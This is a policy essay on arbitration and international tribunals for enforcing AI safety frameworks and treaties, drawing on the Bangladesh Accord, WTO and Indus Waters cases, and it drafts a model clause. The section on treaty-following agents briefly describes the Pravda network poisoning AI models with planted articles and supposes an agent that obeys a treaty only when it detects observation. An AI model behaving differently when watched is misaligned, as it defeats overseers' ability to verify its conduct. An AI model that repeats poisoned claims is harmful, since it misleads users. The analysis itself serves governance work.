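Article 5 of the Accord set out two steps. A complaint went first to the Steering Committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. The committee had up to three union members, up to three company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process". The drafters made the New York Convention applicable to any award, but they were careless about procedure. They cited the Model Law of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, when they needed something like UNCITRAL's Arbitration Rules. The Model Law is a template for national legislation. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains that the clause did not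 specify how to appoint arbitrators, where the arbitration would have its seat, which country's law applied or who would administer the case. Roger Alford had spotted such problems in the week the unions signed and guessed, in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013), that the parties would "muddle through".

IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. They alleged that both brands had failed to make suppliers complete repairs on time and had failed to negotiate terms under which the suppliers could pay for the repairs. Both brands denied this. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, acted as registry, and the same three arbitrators heard both cases.

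The brands first tried to stop the claims from being heard. The Steering Committee had investigated both complaints and failed to agree on either. In the October case, all three company members rejected the complaint and all three union members supported it. The brands argued that Article 5 allowed an appeal only from a decision, and that a deadlock was not a decision. If they had been right, the company members could have prevented any arbitration by voting together.

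On 4 September 2017 the tribunal rejected the argument, relying closely on the agreement's text (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Procedural Order No. 2*, 2017). Article 5 prescribed no form for a decision, and a 21-day deadline suggested that the signatories had not expected a long written procedure. The committee had appointed investigators, taken evidence from the brands and recorded an outcome in writing, and the tribunal thought that was enough. The ruling that the unions could bring their claims came fourteen months after the first notice.

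It would probably have taken longer if the brands had been less cooperative. Both thought Article 5 was seriously defective, but they agreed to use the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules for these disputes only. The parties also agreed on The Hague as the seat and asked the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to appoint the presiding arbitrator. They never agreed whether Dutch or Bangladeshi law governed the Accord, and the cases ended before the tribunal had to choose.

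Both cases settled. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), the tribunal had directed the parties to produce documents by 21 November 2017. Two days later, the parties to the July case suspended the proceedings, and by 15 December they had settled. The October case settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to their law firm, Covington (2018). A hearing was due in March. The timing suggests that disclosure and the approaching hearing put pressure on the brands, but their reasons for settling are confidential.

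In the October case, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 a factory, and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). No separate figure for the July case is public. When both cases closed in July 2018, UNI Global Union (2018) put the payments under the two settlements at more than $2.3 million. The October settlement alone came to $2.3 million, so the other brand's contribution remains unclear.

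The effect on safety is also hard to measure. IndustriALL reports that none of the October brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the case began. A year later, one factory had raised its share of completed repairs from about half to more than 90 per cent, but many others were still near half. This is the winning side's account, and the confidentiality terms prevent the brands' representatives from responding to it.

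The Accord cases are good evidence that an arbitration clause can lead a reluctant company to settle. They are weaker evidence about rulings and enforcement, because the tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken its promises and no court had to enforce an award.

The signatories kept the appeal from the Steering Committee to arbitration in the 2018 version of the Accord, and improved it by specifying the UNCITRAL Rules, a seat in The Hague, administration by the Permanent Court of Arbitration and Dutch law. Levine and Ambast note that over 180 brands signed within months, so the two cases had not deterred the industry. Levine had been the tribunal's secretary, but the number of signatories does not depend on her judgment.

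An International Accord followed in 2021, with an optional streamlined arbitration procedure (The Fashion Law, *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*). It started with 77 brands and had 199 by October 2023 (IndustriALL, *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*, 2023). The signatories then renewed it as a legally binding agreement for three years, with an automatic three-year extension (International Accord, 2023).

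### Judging a technical code

The Accord tribunal did not decide whether there had been a breach, but arbitrators in sport have decided that question under a detailed technical code. In *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland decided whether Russia's agency had complied with the World Anti-Doping Code. The world agency had lifted an earlier suspension of the Russian agency in 2018, but made this conditional on receiving authentic data from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory. Investigators copied the data in January 2019, compared it with an older copy from a whistleblower, and found that someone had deleted and altered records.

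The Russian agency disputed the charge, and the dispute went to arbitration under the Code. The three arbitrators unanimously found the agency non-compliant because it had failed to ensure that authentic data reached the world agency, even though other Russian authorities had controlled the laboratory's data. The brands in the Bangladesh cases had similarly made promises about premises that other people ran. An AI developer could likewise promise that its cloud provider will protect a model, and be held responsible if the provider does not.

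The arbitrators agreed with the world agency that there had been a breach, but they restricted Russian participation in major sporting events for two years instead of the four it had asked for. They considered proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly, and said that the lighter sanction did not endorse the Russian authorities' conduct. Critics saw the reduction as leniency, and the independence of sports arbitrators is also disputed. Drafters therefore can't assume that defining a duty precisely will make the remedy predictable.

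The case also depended on advantages that disputes over AI safety commitments lack. The duty was to hand over a particular set of data, and investigators had another copy to check it against. Sports bodies that had accepted the Code could enforce the sanction themselves by excluding teams and flags from events. No comparable group of organisations controls whether a developer may release a model.

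### What the Hague Rules add

Ordinary arbitration rules are designed for disputes between two businesses over money. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration adapt them to disputes over harm to people. A private working group of lawyers and academics launched the Hague Rules in December 2019, and Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, chaired the drafting team. CILC's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (2019) records the launch at the Peace Palace. Linklaters' *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* explains that the Rules build on UNCITRAL's and come with model clauses.

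The additions in the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration address several difficulties of the Accord cases. They provide for more openness and for claims with many parties, and they include a code of conduct for arbitrators that deals with conflicts of interest. A tribunal can order temporary measures to prevent serious harm, without the usual requirement that the harm be irreparable. Allens' *The new Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (2020) says the rules are likely to suit complaints from local communities and contractual human rights commitments, such as those in a supply chain. An AI safety framework that became a contractual promise would be similar to those commitments.

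A company still has to agree to arbitrate under the Rules. No arbitration under them appears to be publicly known, although a confidential case could exist. Their clearest influence so far is on other rules. The *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2021) adapt them for agreements between unions and multinational companies. These labour rules provide for a single arbitrator unless the parties want more, and set a target of 180 days for the award. The administering body may publish the parties' names, and the public can read the notice of claim, the response and the award, though the parties can agree otherwise.

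The full text, which the International Accord publishes, also addresses the New York Convention's commercial limit by having the parties agree to treat any dispute under the rules as arising from a commercial relationship. This makes a court less likely to refuse enforcement, but a court that applies its own law might not accept the label. Another provision requires the tribunal to give a fair opportunity to a party that faces obstacles such as cost, language or fear of reprisals. An AI company's employees might need that protection as much as garment workers do.

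### A clause for an AI safety framework

Labour groups have already turned their experience of the Accord into standard wording. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Model Arbitration Clauses for the Resolution of Disputes Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020), which it wrote with three other organisations, aims at a process that claimants can afford and courts will enforce. An AI version would have to cover at least the following points, here in plain words:

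1. **Promise.** The developer will follow the attached version of its safety framework. A new version takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to models already released.
2. **Specific duties.** Before each major release, an independent auditor will list the safeguards that the framework requires, the test for each and the deadline. The developer will meet that list or publish its objections before release.
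3. **Claimants.** The organisations named in the contract may bring a claim, whether or not they have suffered a loss. Competing developers may not.
4. **First step.** A claimant will first send its complaint to the developer and the auditor. If they have not resolved it within 21 days, for any reason, the claimant may begin arbitration.
5. **Tribunal.** There will be three arbitrators, at least one with experience of testing AI models. None may have a recent financial tie to a developer or claimant. If a side does not appoint its arbitrator within 14 days, the Permanent Court of Arbitration will.
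6. **Rules and law.** The Hague Rules apply, the seat is The Hague, and Dutch law governs the contract. The parties regard their relationship as commercial for the purposes of the New York Convention.
7. **Evidence.** The developer will give the tribunal and its experts secure access to the model, test results, incident records and relevant staff. If it withholds evidence without good reason, the tribunal may assume that the evidence supports the claim.
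8. **Remedies.** The tribunal may declare a breach, order the missing test or safeguard, suspend a release until the developer complies, and order payment into an independent safety fund up to a stated limit. It may also make temporary orders, including through an emergency procedure.
9. **Publication.** The administering body will publish the parties' names, the promise in dispute and the award or settlement. The tribunal may remove trade secrets and details that would help someone misuse a model.
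10. **Costs and exit.** The developer will pay the tribunal's fees unless the claim was plainly unfounded. It may leave the agreement on a year's notice but remains answerable for earlier conduct.

The words "for any reason" in the fourth point would have defeated the brands' objection about deadlock. The sixth point fills gaps that the parties to the Accord had to fill when they were already in dispute. The second matters most, because it gives arbitrators something more definite to apply than the framework itself, and it would have revealed the disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex before the release. The right figures are debatable, particularly the notice periods, which are long by the standards of AI development.

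### Why would a developer sign?

The brands signed the Accord within weeks of a disaster that killed workers making clothes for Western shops. Unions had organised the workers, and customers could identify the brands by their labels. AI developers have not faced quite the same pressure, and a company that rejects arbitration keeps the right to judge its own compliance.

Buyers could give developers a reason to accept arbitration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and require leading AI companies they buy from to have explicit insurance cover for AI-related risks. A government department or an insurer could demand an arbitration clause in the same way. A developer might also accept arbitration because customers would believe an enforceable promise more readily than a voluntary one.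 This benefit is plausible, but no AI developer has tested it yet.

Even a developer willing to accept arbitration would have a reason to weaken its promises first, as The Midas Project accused Anthropic of doing shortly before SB 53 took effect. Unions helped to write the Accord, which limited the brands' ability to weaken their promises, but a developer normally writes its own safety framework. All twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provide for later updates, and xAI has since dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. An arbitration clause could delay such a change but could not prevent it for long if the developer alone writes the framework.

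### Who would bring the claim?

Under the Accord, only a party to the agreement could start a case. Campaign groups could sign as witnesses, but this gave them no right to arbitrate. Workers could complain to the safety inspector, but they depended on the global unions to bring a claim. This worked reasonably well because the unions had affiliates in the industry, and the Accord published inspection reports that identified factories that had fallen behind.

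People who might suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack have no union to bring a claim for them. Customers and insurers can show a financial loss, but they may accept a private refund and drop the safety complaint. Employees may learn of a breach first and have the most to lose by reporting it. Campaign groups are more likely to persist, though few could easily afford a case. In the Accord arbitrations, the unions had to deposit €150,000 towards the tribunal's costs, while their lawyers worked for free. A small panel of independently funded organisations with the right to bring claims seems the best answer. If the developer chose and paid them, it could pick organisations unlikely to complain.

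### Vague duties and secret cases

Many promises in developers' safety frameworks would give arbitrators little to apply. In extracts collected by METR, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy highly capable models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and Amazon undertakes to apply "appropriate safeguards". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility. A tribunal applying such terms could limit itself to asking whether the developer had made an honest and rational judgment, but then the developer would rarely lose. If the tribunal instead decided for itself how much risk was acceptable, three privately appointed people would be setting public policy.

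The auditor's list in the model clause is meant to avoid both outcomes by copying the Accord's safety inspector. But the inspector could refer to established building, fire and electrical standards. Brundage and colleagues think auditors cannot yet provide the two highest of their four assurance levels, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. For now, arbitration is better suited to promises that a developer will run a particular test, publish a report or wait for an outside review than to promises that a model is safe.

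Secrecy is easier to fix, provided the drafters deal with it early. The Accord tribunal found a "genuine public interest" in the agreement, which covered more than 1,600 factories and over two million workers. It allowed publication of basic information and redacted orders, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017) explains. But it kept the brands' names secret, mainly because the Accord itself kept confidential any information linking a brand to particular factories. The public therefore knows that two brands paid to end claims over dangerous factories, but not which ones.

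An AI developer would have a much stronger case for keeping some evidence secret than for hiding its name or the promise in dispute. A description of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker, but customers and regulators need to know who made the promise and what it was. A company is unlikely to agree to publication after someone has accused it, so the contract has to provide for it from the start.

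### Competition law

The Accord bound many competing brands to one agreement. Rival AI developers might want something similar, because each could then accept a costly delay knowing that the others had to do the same. But a promise among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel, and safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Courts usually treat genuine technical standards more leniently, so an agreement on how to test products carries less legal risk than an agreement to delay their release.

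The competition-law problem could arise again when someone tries to enforce the award. In *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice treated the ban on anti-competitive agreements as a matter of public policy, which a national court may have to apply when a party challenges an award. A developer that lost the arbitration could therefore argue that its own promise was unlawful. If rivals could bring claims, they could also use them to inspect a competitor's documents or delay its release.

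For these reasons, the model clause excludes competitors as claimants. Each developer would sign separately with the same outside organisations, without exchanging release dates or making its promise depend on what the others do. In the United States, developers could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it intended to challenge the arrangement. Separate contracts reduce the legal risk, but they might also make developers less willing to sign, because each would have to accept a delay without knowing that its rivals would wait too.

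## The case for an international tribunal between states

If two states agree by treaty to limit how powerful an AI model anyone may train, each can impose the limit on its own companies by law. No developer then has to accept a delay while its competitors carry on, as can happen under separate contracts. But each state must trust the other to enforce the limit, and someone has to decide whether an accusation of cheating is true.

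The argument for having an independent tribunal judge compliance starts from two fears a state may have before it signs: that its rival will cheat and deny it, or that its rival will accuse it falsely as an excuse to leave the treaty or impose sanctions. If each state judges the other, a state that complies has no protection against a false accusation, and other governments can't easily tell whether an accusation is true. A tribunal that neither side controls makes false accusations harder to sustain and true ones more credible to the allies whose support the accuser may need. That makes signing less risky for a state that intends to comply, so it should be willing to accept stricter limits.

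Trade law offers some support for an international tribunal. In the 1980s the United States often decided for itself that another country's trade practices were unfair and threatened tariffs in response. Other governments accepted the binding dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 partly to restrain this. Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that sets out the procedure, forbids members from deciding on their own that another member has broken the rules.

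Nuclear arms control is the main counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without a tribunal. They discussed suspected breaches in joint commissions, and each kept the final judgment for itself. States may prefer this arrangement when their security is at stake. However, those treaties mostly limited large objects that satellites could count. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing, so an AI treaty would probably produce more accusations that the two sides could not resolve from images.

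### Who proposes a tribunal for AI

The clearest proposal is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It suggests a broad treaty with more specific protocols attached. The first protocol, on AI safety, would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. States would leave the lowest tier alone, license the second, allow only a joint international laboratory to build the third, and prohibit the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. A state would breach the protocol if it let anyone under its control build a prohibited system.

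The protocol would create five institutions, including an "adjudicator" to hear disputes between states. It would apply existing international law and any new legal frameworks that the treaty's council adopted. It would also hear cases from places without adequate laws, for example on who is liable for damage that an AI system causes. A separate scientific commission would assess how risky different systems are, and an agency would monitor compliance, so the adjudicator could start from their technical findings.

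The adjudicator would send its findings to the council, with recommended remedies or penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their proposals preliminary, and they do not specify who the judges would be, how a case would begin, how long it could take or how the council would vote. If enforcement required a unanimous vote, a state that lost its case could veto the penalty.

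*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) is an earlier proposal for a different kind of adjudication. Under the proposal, AI systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference such as killing or the destruction of their property. An AI system's behaviour is defined as acceptable only if a designated system of adjudication would judge it so under a convention listing the protected rights. The adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases directly. Developers would train AI systems to predict the rulings and to reject any plan likely to violate someone's rights.

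Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's central proposal, judges would assess an AI system's behaviour, giving developers an authoritative answer about what a machine may do. They would not decide whether one state has broken its promise to another. The proposal also excludes military uses, which are among the most likely subjects of disputes between governments. It is mainly relevant here because it shows that a tribunal's rulings could guide AI systems as well as states.

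Other plans leave judgment of disputes to politics or to a later agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Article XII requires states in dispute to consult each other and seek a settlement "by negotiation or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". Those means could include arbitration, but only if the accused state agreed to it after the accusation.

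The draft also requires states to report anyone suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures. It provides for negotiations on an agency to verify compliance but does not create one. Miotti could defend this approach as a way to get a treaty signed quickly, because governments can agree on a numerical limit more easily than on a court. But governments could still disagree about how to interpret the limit, such as whether to count the computing power used to generate a model's training data.

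Miotti's group, ControlAI, later published *A Narrow Path*, which calls for international institutions strong enough to keep controls on AI from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. China formally proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025, and an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog recommends giving such a body authority to monitor compliance. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* suggest that the International Court of Justice could authorise the enforcement of AI rules. But the Court cannot enforce its own judgments. A state that wins there can ask the Security Council to act, but a permanent member could again use its veto.

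### How the World Trade Organization decides a dispute

The proposals for AI contain so little procedure that a working example has to come from another field. The WTO has the busiest system for disputes between states. Its members filed more than 630 complaints between 1995 and early 2025, many of which ended without a ruling. Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies went through every main step of the WTO's process.

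A WTO case begins with consultations, which Brazil requested in September 2002. If talks do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member has a seat. The accused state can block the request once. At the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless the members decide by consensus against it, and the complainant alone can prevent that consensus. If the parties cannot agree on the panellists, the WTO's director-general appoints them.

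The panel takes evidence and writes a report. It is supposed to finish within six to nine months, although the cotton panel took about eighteen. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the report, which makes it binding, unless all the members present agree to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic, because rejection would need the winner's agreement. Before 1995, a single objection, even the loser's, could stop a report from becoming binding.

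Either side can first appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body was designed to have seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each case. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the Appellate Body's reports in the same nearly automatic way. The United States lost its cotton appeal in March 2005.

The loser then has a reasonable period to change its law or policy. If it doesn't, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set the amount if the loser disputes it, and retaliation may not exceed the harm the breach is causing. Brazil received permission in November 2009 but never had to use it, because the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farming and settled the case in 2014 with another $300 million.

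Retaliation is less useful to a small country. In 2007, after Antigua and Barbuda won a case about American restrictions on online gambling, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Antigua bought so little from the United States that tariffs would mostly have hurt its own consumers, and the restrictions stayed.

### How the appeals body stopped working

Under WTO rules, it was almost impossible for a member to block a ruling, but any member could block a judge's appointment to the Appellate Body because appointments required every member's agreement. The United States refused a second term to a South Korean judge in 2016 because of his rulings, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. Two of the last three judges finished their terms in December 2019, which left too few to hear new appeals. The remaining judge's term ended a year later.

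The American government argued that the Appellate Body had created obligations that members never accepted, treated its own decisions as binding precedent and ignored its 90-day deadline. These complaints began before the first Trump administration, and some other members shared some of them. But most members wanted to reform the appeals system while it continued to work. A group that grew to 130 members has repeatedly proposed filling the Appellate Body's seats, without success.

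WTO panels still hear cases, but a losing state can now appeal to a body that has no judges. The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the ruling never becomes binding. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States appealed a month later, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It had argued that the tariffs were necessary for national security and that no panel may review a state's judgment about its own security. A government could make the same argument about almost any limit in an AI treaty.

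In 2020 the EU and other WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses an existing WTO rule that allows two members to settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise in advance to take any appeal in their disputes with one another to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The arbitrators aim to decide within 90 days. Their award is binding without a vote, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate.

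After the United Kingdom joined in June 2025, the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU countries individually. They included China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Australia, but not the United States or India. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In the second award, issued in July 2025, arbitrators reversed part of a panel's report and found against China over court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

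These cases are modest evidence that China will submit some of its economic policies to binding outside review, although it rejected the 2016 award against its claims in the South China Sea. States can still resolve many trade disputes among themselves without the United States, but an AI treaty that either the United States or China refused to join would leave one of the two leading AI industries outside the tribunal's reach.

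### The three tiers of the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty (1960), which the World Bank helped negotiate, is in some respects a closer model because it binds India and Pakistan, hostile neighbours that both now have nuclear weapons. The treaty gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers only within detailed design limits, so many disputes concern whether a particular dam complies.

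Under Article IX of the Indus Waters Treaty, a question goes first to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner each from India and Pakistan. If they cannot agree, either can refer the question to a neutral expert, a highly qualified engineer, if it is on a list of technical matters annexed to the treaty. The expert's decision on those matters is final and binding. Other disputes, such as those over what the treaty means, go to a seven-member court of arbitration. Each country appoints two members, and the other three are a chair, an engineer and a lawyer. If the two governments cannot agree on those three, outsiders named in the treaty can choose them, including the UN Secretary-General, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Lord Chief Justice of England.

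Both upper tiers worked at first. In 2007 a neutral expert largely approved India's Baglihar dam but required some changes to its design. In 2013 a court of arbitration allowed India to divert water for its Kishenganga plant as long as it left a minimum flow in the river. Both governments took part in both cases.

The sequence broke down when each government chose a different tier. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle, while India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank, which has a formal role in appointments, said it could not decide between them and paused both processes. In October 2022 it let both go ahead, even though it had warned that they could produce contradictory results. India took part in the expert's proceedings but boycotted the court, which it considered illegal. The court sat with five members,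 without the two India could have appointed, and ruled in July 2023 that it had the power to hear the case. In January 2025 the expert also ruled that he could decide the questions put to him.

Three months later, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced that it would hold the treaty, which had survived three wars, "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. In June 2025 the court held that the treaty does not allow either side to suspend it alone and that the court could still decide a pending case despite India's announcement. In August 2025 it interpreted the design limits, ruling that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's use and that India's plants must meet the treaty's requirements even where engineers would prefer another design. The court also held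 that its legal interpretations bind neutral experts, which should reduce the risk of contradictory rulings. India rejected both decisions.

### What would suit an AI treaty

An AI treaty could handle rulings as the WTO does and appointments as the Indus treaty does. At the WTO, the accused state cannot stop a case or veto the report by itself, but it can help block appointments until the court has no judges. Under the Indus treaty, India could not prevent the court from sitting by refusing to name arbitrators. For AI, the states could designate outside officials to appoint someone to any vacant seat within a fixed time. Choosing those officials would be harder than it was in 1960, since China might object to the head of an American university and the United States to a UN official. But the two governments could each strike names from a longer list before any dispute arose.

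The Indus Waters Treaty's division of labour also suits AI, because it separates questions that the disputes over developers' frameworks tended to mix. Engineers could decide whether a training run exceeded a limit, and lawyers could decide what the limit covers. But many accusations will involve both kinds of question, as the dispute over the two Indian plants did. An AI treaty should therefore make one person, perhaps the tribunal's president, responsible for assigning each question to the engineers or the lawyers, and a party that dislikes the choice should not be able to take the question elsewhere.

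The WTO's remedy is much less suitable. Trade retaliation is meant to restore a balance, and a country that has lost exports can receive roughly equivalent benefits or, as Brazil did, money. Even in trade, this repayment is incomplete because the WTO normally awards nothing for harm suffered before the deadline to comply. If a state lets a company train a prohibited model, the equivalent response would be for the other state to train one too, which would add a second dangerous model. Money would not help much either. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, investigators may never be able to prove that every copy is gone. A later ruling also cannot undo mass deaths or a model's escape from human control.

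A tribunal for these cases would need the power to order a halt before its final decision. WTO rules give panels no such power. The Indus court does have it, and in 2011 it barred India, until the final award, from building permanent works on the riverbed at Kishenganga that might restrict the river's flow. Stopping construction works well as a temporary measure because a half-built dam does little harm. Pausing a training run is similar, though the developer loses time and money. Recalling a model would not work as well once thousands of people had downloaded it, so an AI treaty that let the tribunal act only after a release would have the same weakness as the WTO rules.

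A state can correct some breaches, such as failing to declare a data centre, delaying an incident report or refusing to let inspectors interview a company's staff. Limited sanctions, like the loss of access to shared research or advanced chips, could give it a reason to do so. WTO-style retaliation might work reasonably well for these breaches, as long as the permitted sanctions did not include building more dangerous AI.

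Neither model has a solution for national security claims. Many trade treaties let states make exceptions to protect their essential security interests, and governments disagree about whether a tribunal may review a state's use of them. In an AI treaty, an exception that each state could judge for itself might cover nearly every serious case, but without one the leading military powers might refuse to sign. A compromise would let a state withhold some evidence from its rival, but not from the tribunal's own security-cleared experts, and would exclude only named activities from review. This would be better than a general security exception, although a government with something to hide would try to classify it as one of the excluded activities.

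The case for a tribunal also depends on how much the states' interests conflict. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) says that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed this, few would cheat deliberately, and a tribunal would mostly clear up honest mistakes and unfounded suspicions, which courts do fairly well. But a government might think its own researchers could control a system that others could not. It would then see an advantage in breaking the limit, and the consequences of an adverse ruling would have to outweigh that advantage. The pressure to cheat might also last a long time, since some proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence potentially for decades.

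### Would treaty-following agents need an interpreter?

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building part of a treaty's enforcement into the AI agents that states use. These agents would carry out a state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. A government that used them would have less need to admit inspectors. It could also reassure its rivals that its agents were not breaking rules for its benefit without orders, a suspicion that is otherwise hard to disprove.

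Suppose two states agree that their agents will not interfere with each other's electricity networks, and a military officer tells an agent to look for weaknesses in the other side's grid. Before it acts, the agent has to decide whether looking counts as interfering. By default it would apply the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which require an interpreter to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose, and what the parties later agreed or did. According to the article, nothing in those rules prevents a machine from applying them to its own conduct.

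Two difficulties make an outside authority attractive. First, a treaty may have several defensible readings, and each state would probably want its AI agents to choose the one that favours it, so the two sides' agents could behave differently under identical words. Second, the evidence of states' later conduct is open to manipulation. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could try to plant false evidence about a treaty in the same way.

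The article suggests that the states could designate a special tribunal as the treaty's authoritative interpreter. The tribunal would rule on incidents after they happened, and could also decide hypothetical cases in advance to find unclear passages in the treaty before an agent did. Agents could consult these decisions and, as the decisions accumulated, use them to work out answers to new cases. Precedents for a designated interpreter include the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

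An interpreter seems more necessary for AI agents than for human officials, because a misreading of a treaty built into a widely used agent could affect every copy, rather than being one official's mistake. By the article's estimate, each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. The first interpreter could be a joint commission instead of a court. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties, so the commission could issue binding explanations whenever both governments agreed on one. A tribunal would be necessary when they disagreed, and those cases are likely to be the important ones.

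Such a tribunal would also face the risks that brought down the WTO's appeals body. WTO members had reserved the power to adopt authoritative interpretations for themselves, yet the Appellate Body came to play a large role in interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that if a tribunal moves too far from what states intended, the AI agents' behaviour will drift with it and the states may withdraw. One safeguard would be to let the states overrule an interpretation for the future by a large majority, or by agreement if there are only two of them. WTO members can already do this by a three-quarters vote but have never used the power, so the tribunal's procedure would have to be easier to start.

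An interpreter could not make the agents trustworthy. A state that intended to ignore a ruling could leave its agents on the old interpretation or use different agents for the forbidden task. An agent might also follow the treaty only when it detected that someone was watching. The article calls today's agents too unreliable for the scheme but expresses hope that more capable ones will make it practical. Even then, inspectors will have to check which agents a state is running and what instructions it has given them.

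A more immediately useful suggestion in the article concerns intent, which is often the hardest thing to prove when an agent intrudes into another country's systems. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is answerable for conduct attributed to it, and its intent is in principle irrelevant unless the rule in question requires it. An AI treaty could therefore declare that the actions of any AI system deployed under a state's jurisdiction or control count as the state's own. A tribunal would then have to establish where the agent came from and what it did, but not whether anyone had ordered the attack. Such a clause could have turned Australia's complaint about OpenAI's agent into a claim against the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers and would have good reason to resist the clause.

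## The case for letting a treaty's own council judge breaches

A tribunal can find that a government broke an AI treaty, but it cannot cut off that government's supply of chips or shut down its data centres. Other governments have to do that, and they face the consequences if sanctions hurt their own companies or a military strike starts a war. Supporters of a treaty council conclude that the governments that must act on a finding should also make it.

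Supporters also argue that powerful states will not let outsiders judge their security. In 1984 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. The United States stopped taking part, withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and, after losing in 1986, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Some treaties give even their own council little authority. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, a council and a conference of member states help settle disputes but cannot impose a resolution, according to *Article VI*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

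A council can also bargain. A WTO panel has to say whether a member broke the rules, but a council can accept late compliance in return for more monitoring, or decide that a small breach isn't worth a crisis. Whether it uses this discretion wisely or to favour some members depends a good deal on who sits on it and how it votes.

### The procedure in MIRI's draft

The most detailed design for AI is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft bans AI training above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Article XI deals with disputes. If American intelligence agencies suspected that a Chinese company was secretly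 exceeding the limit, the case would go as follows:

1. The United States notifies China, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical staff. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days.
2. If that does not resolve the matter, the United States can ask the council to help clarify and adjudicate it. The council shares any relevant information it has. It can tell the technical staff to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
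3. The United States can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. If the council approves, China must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
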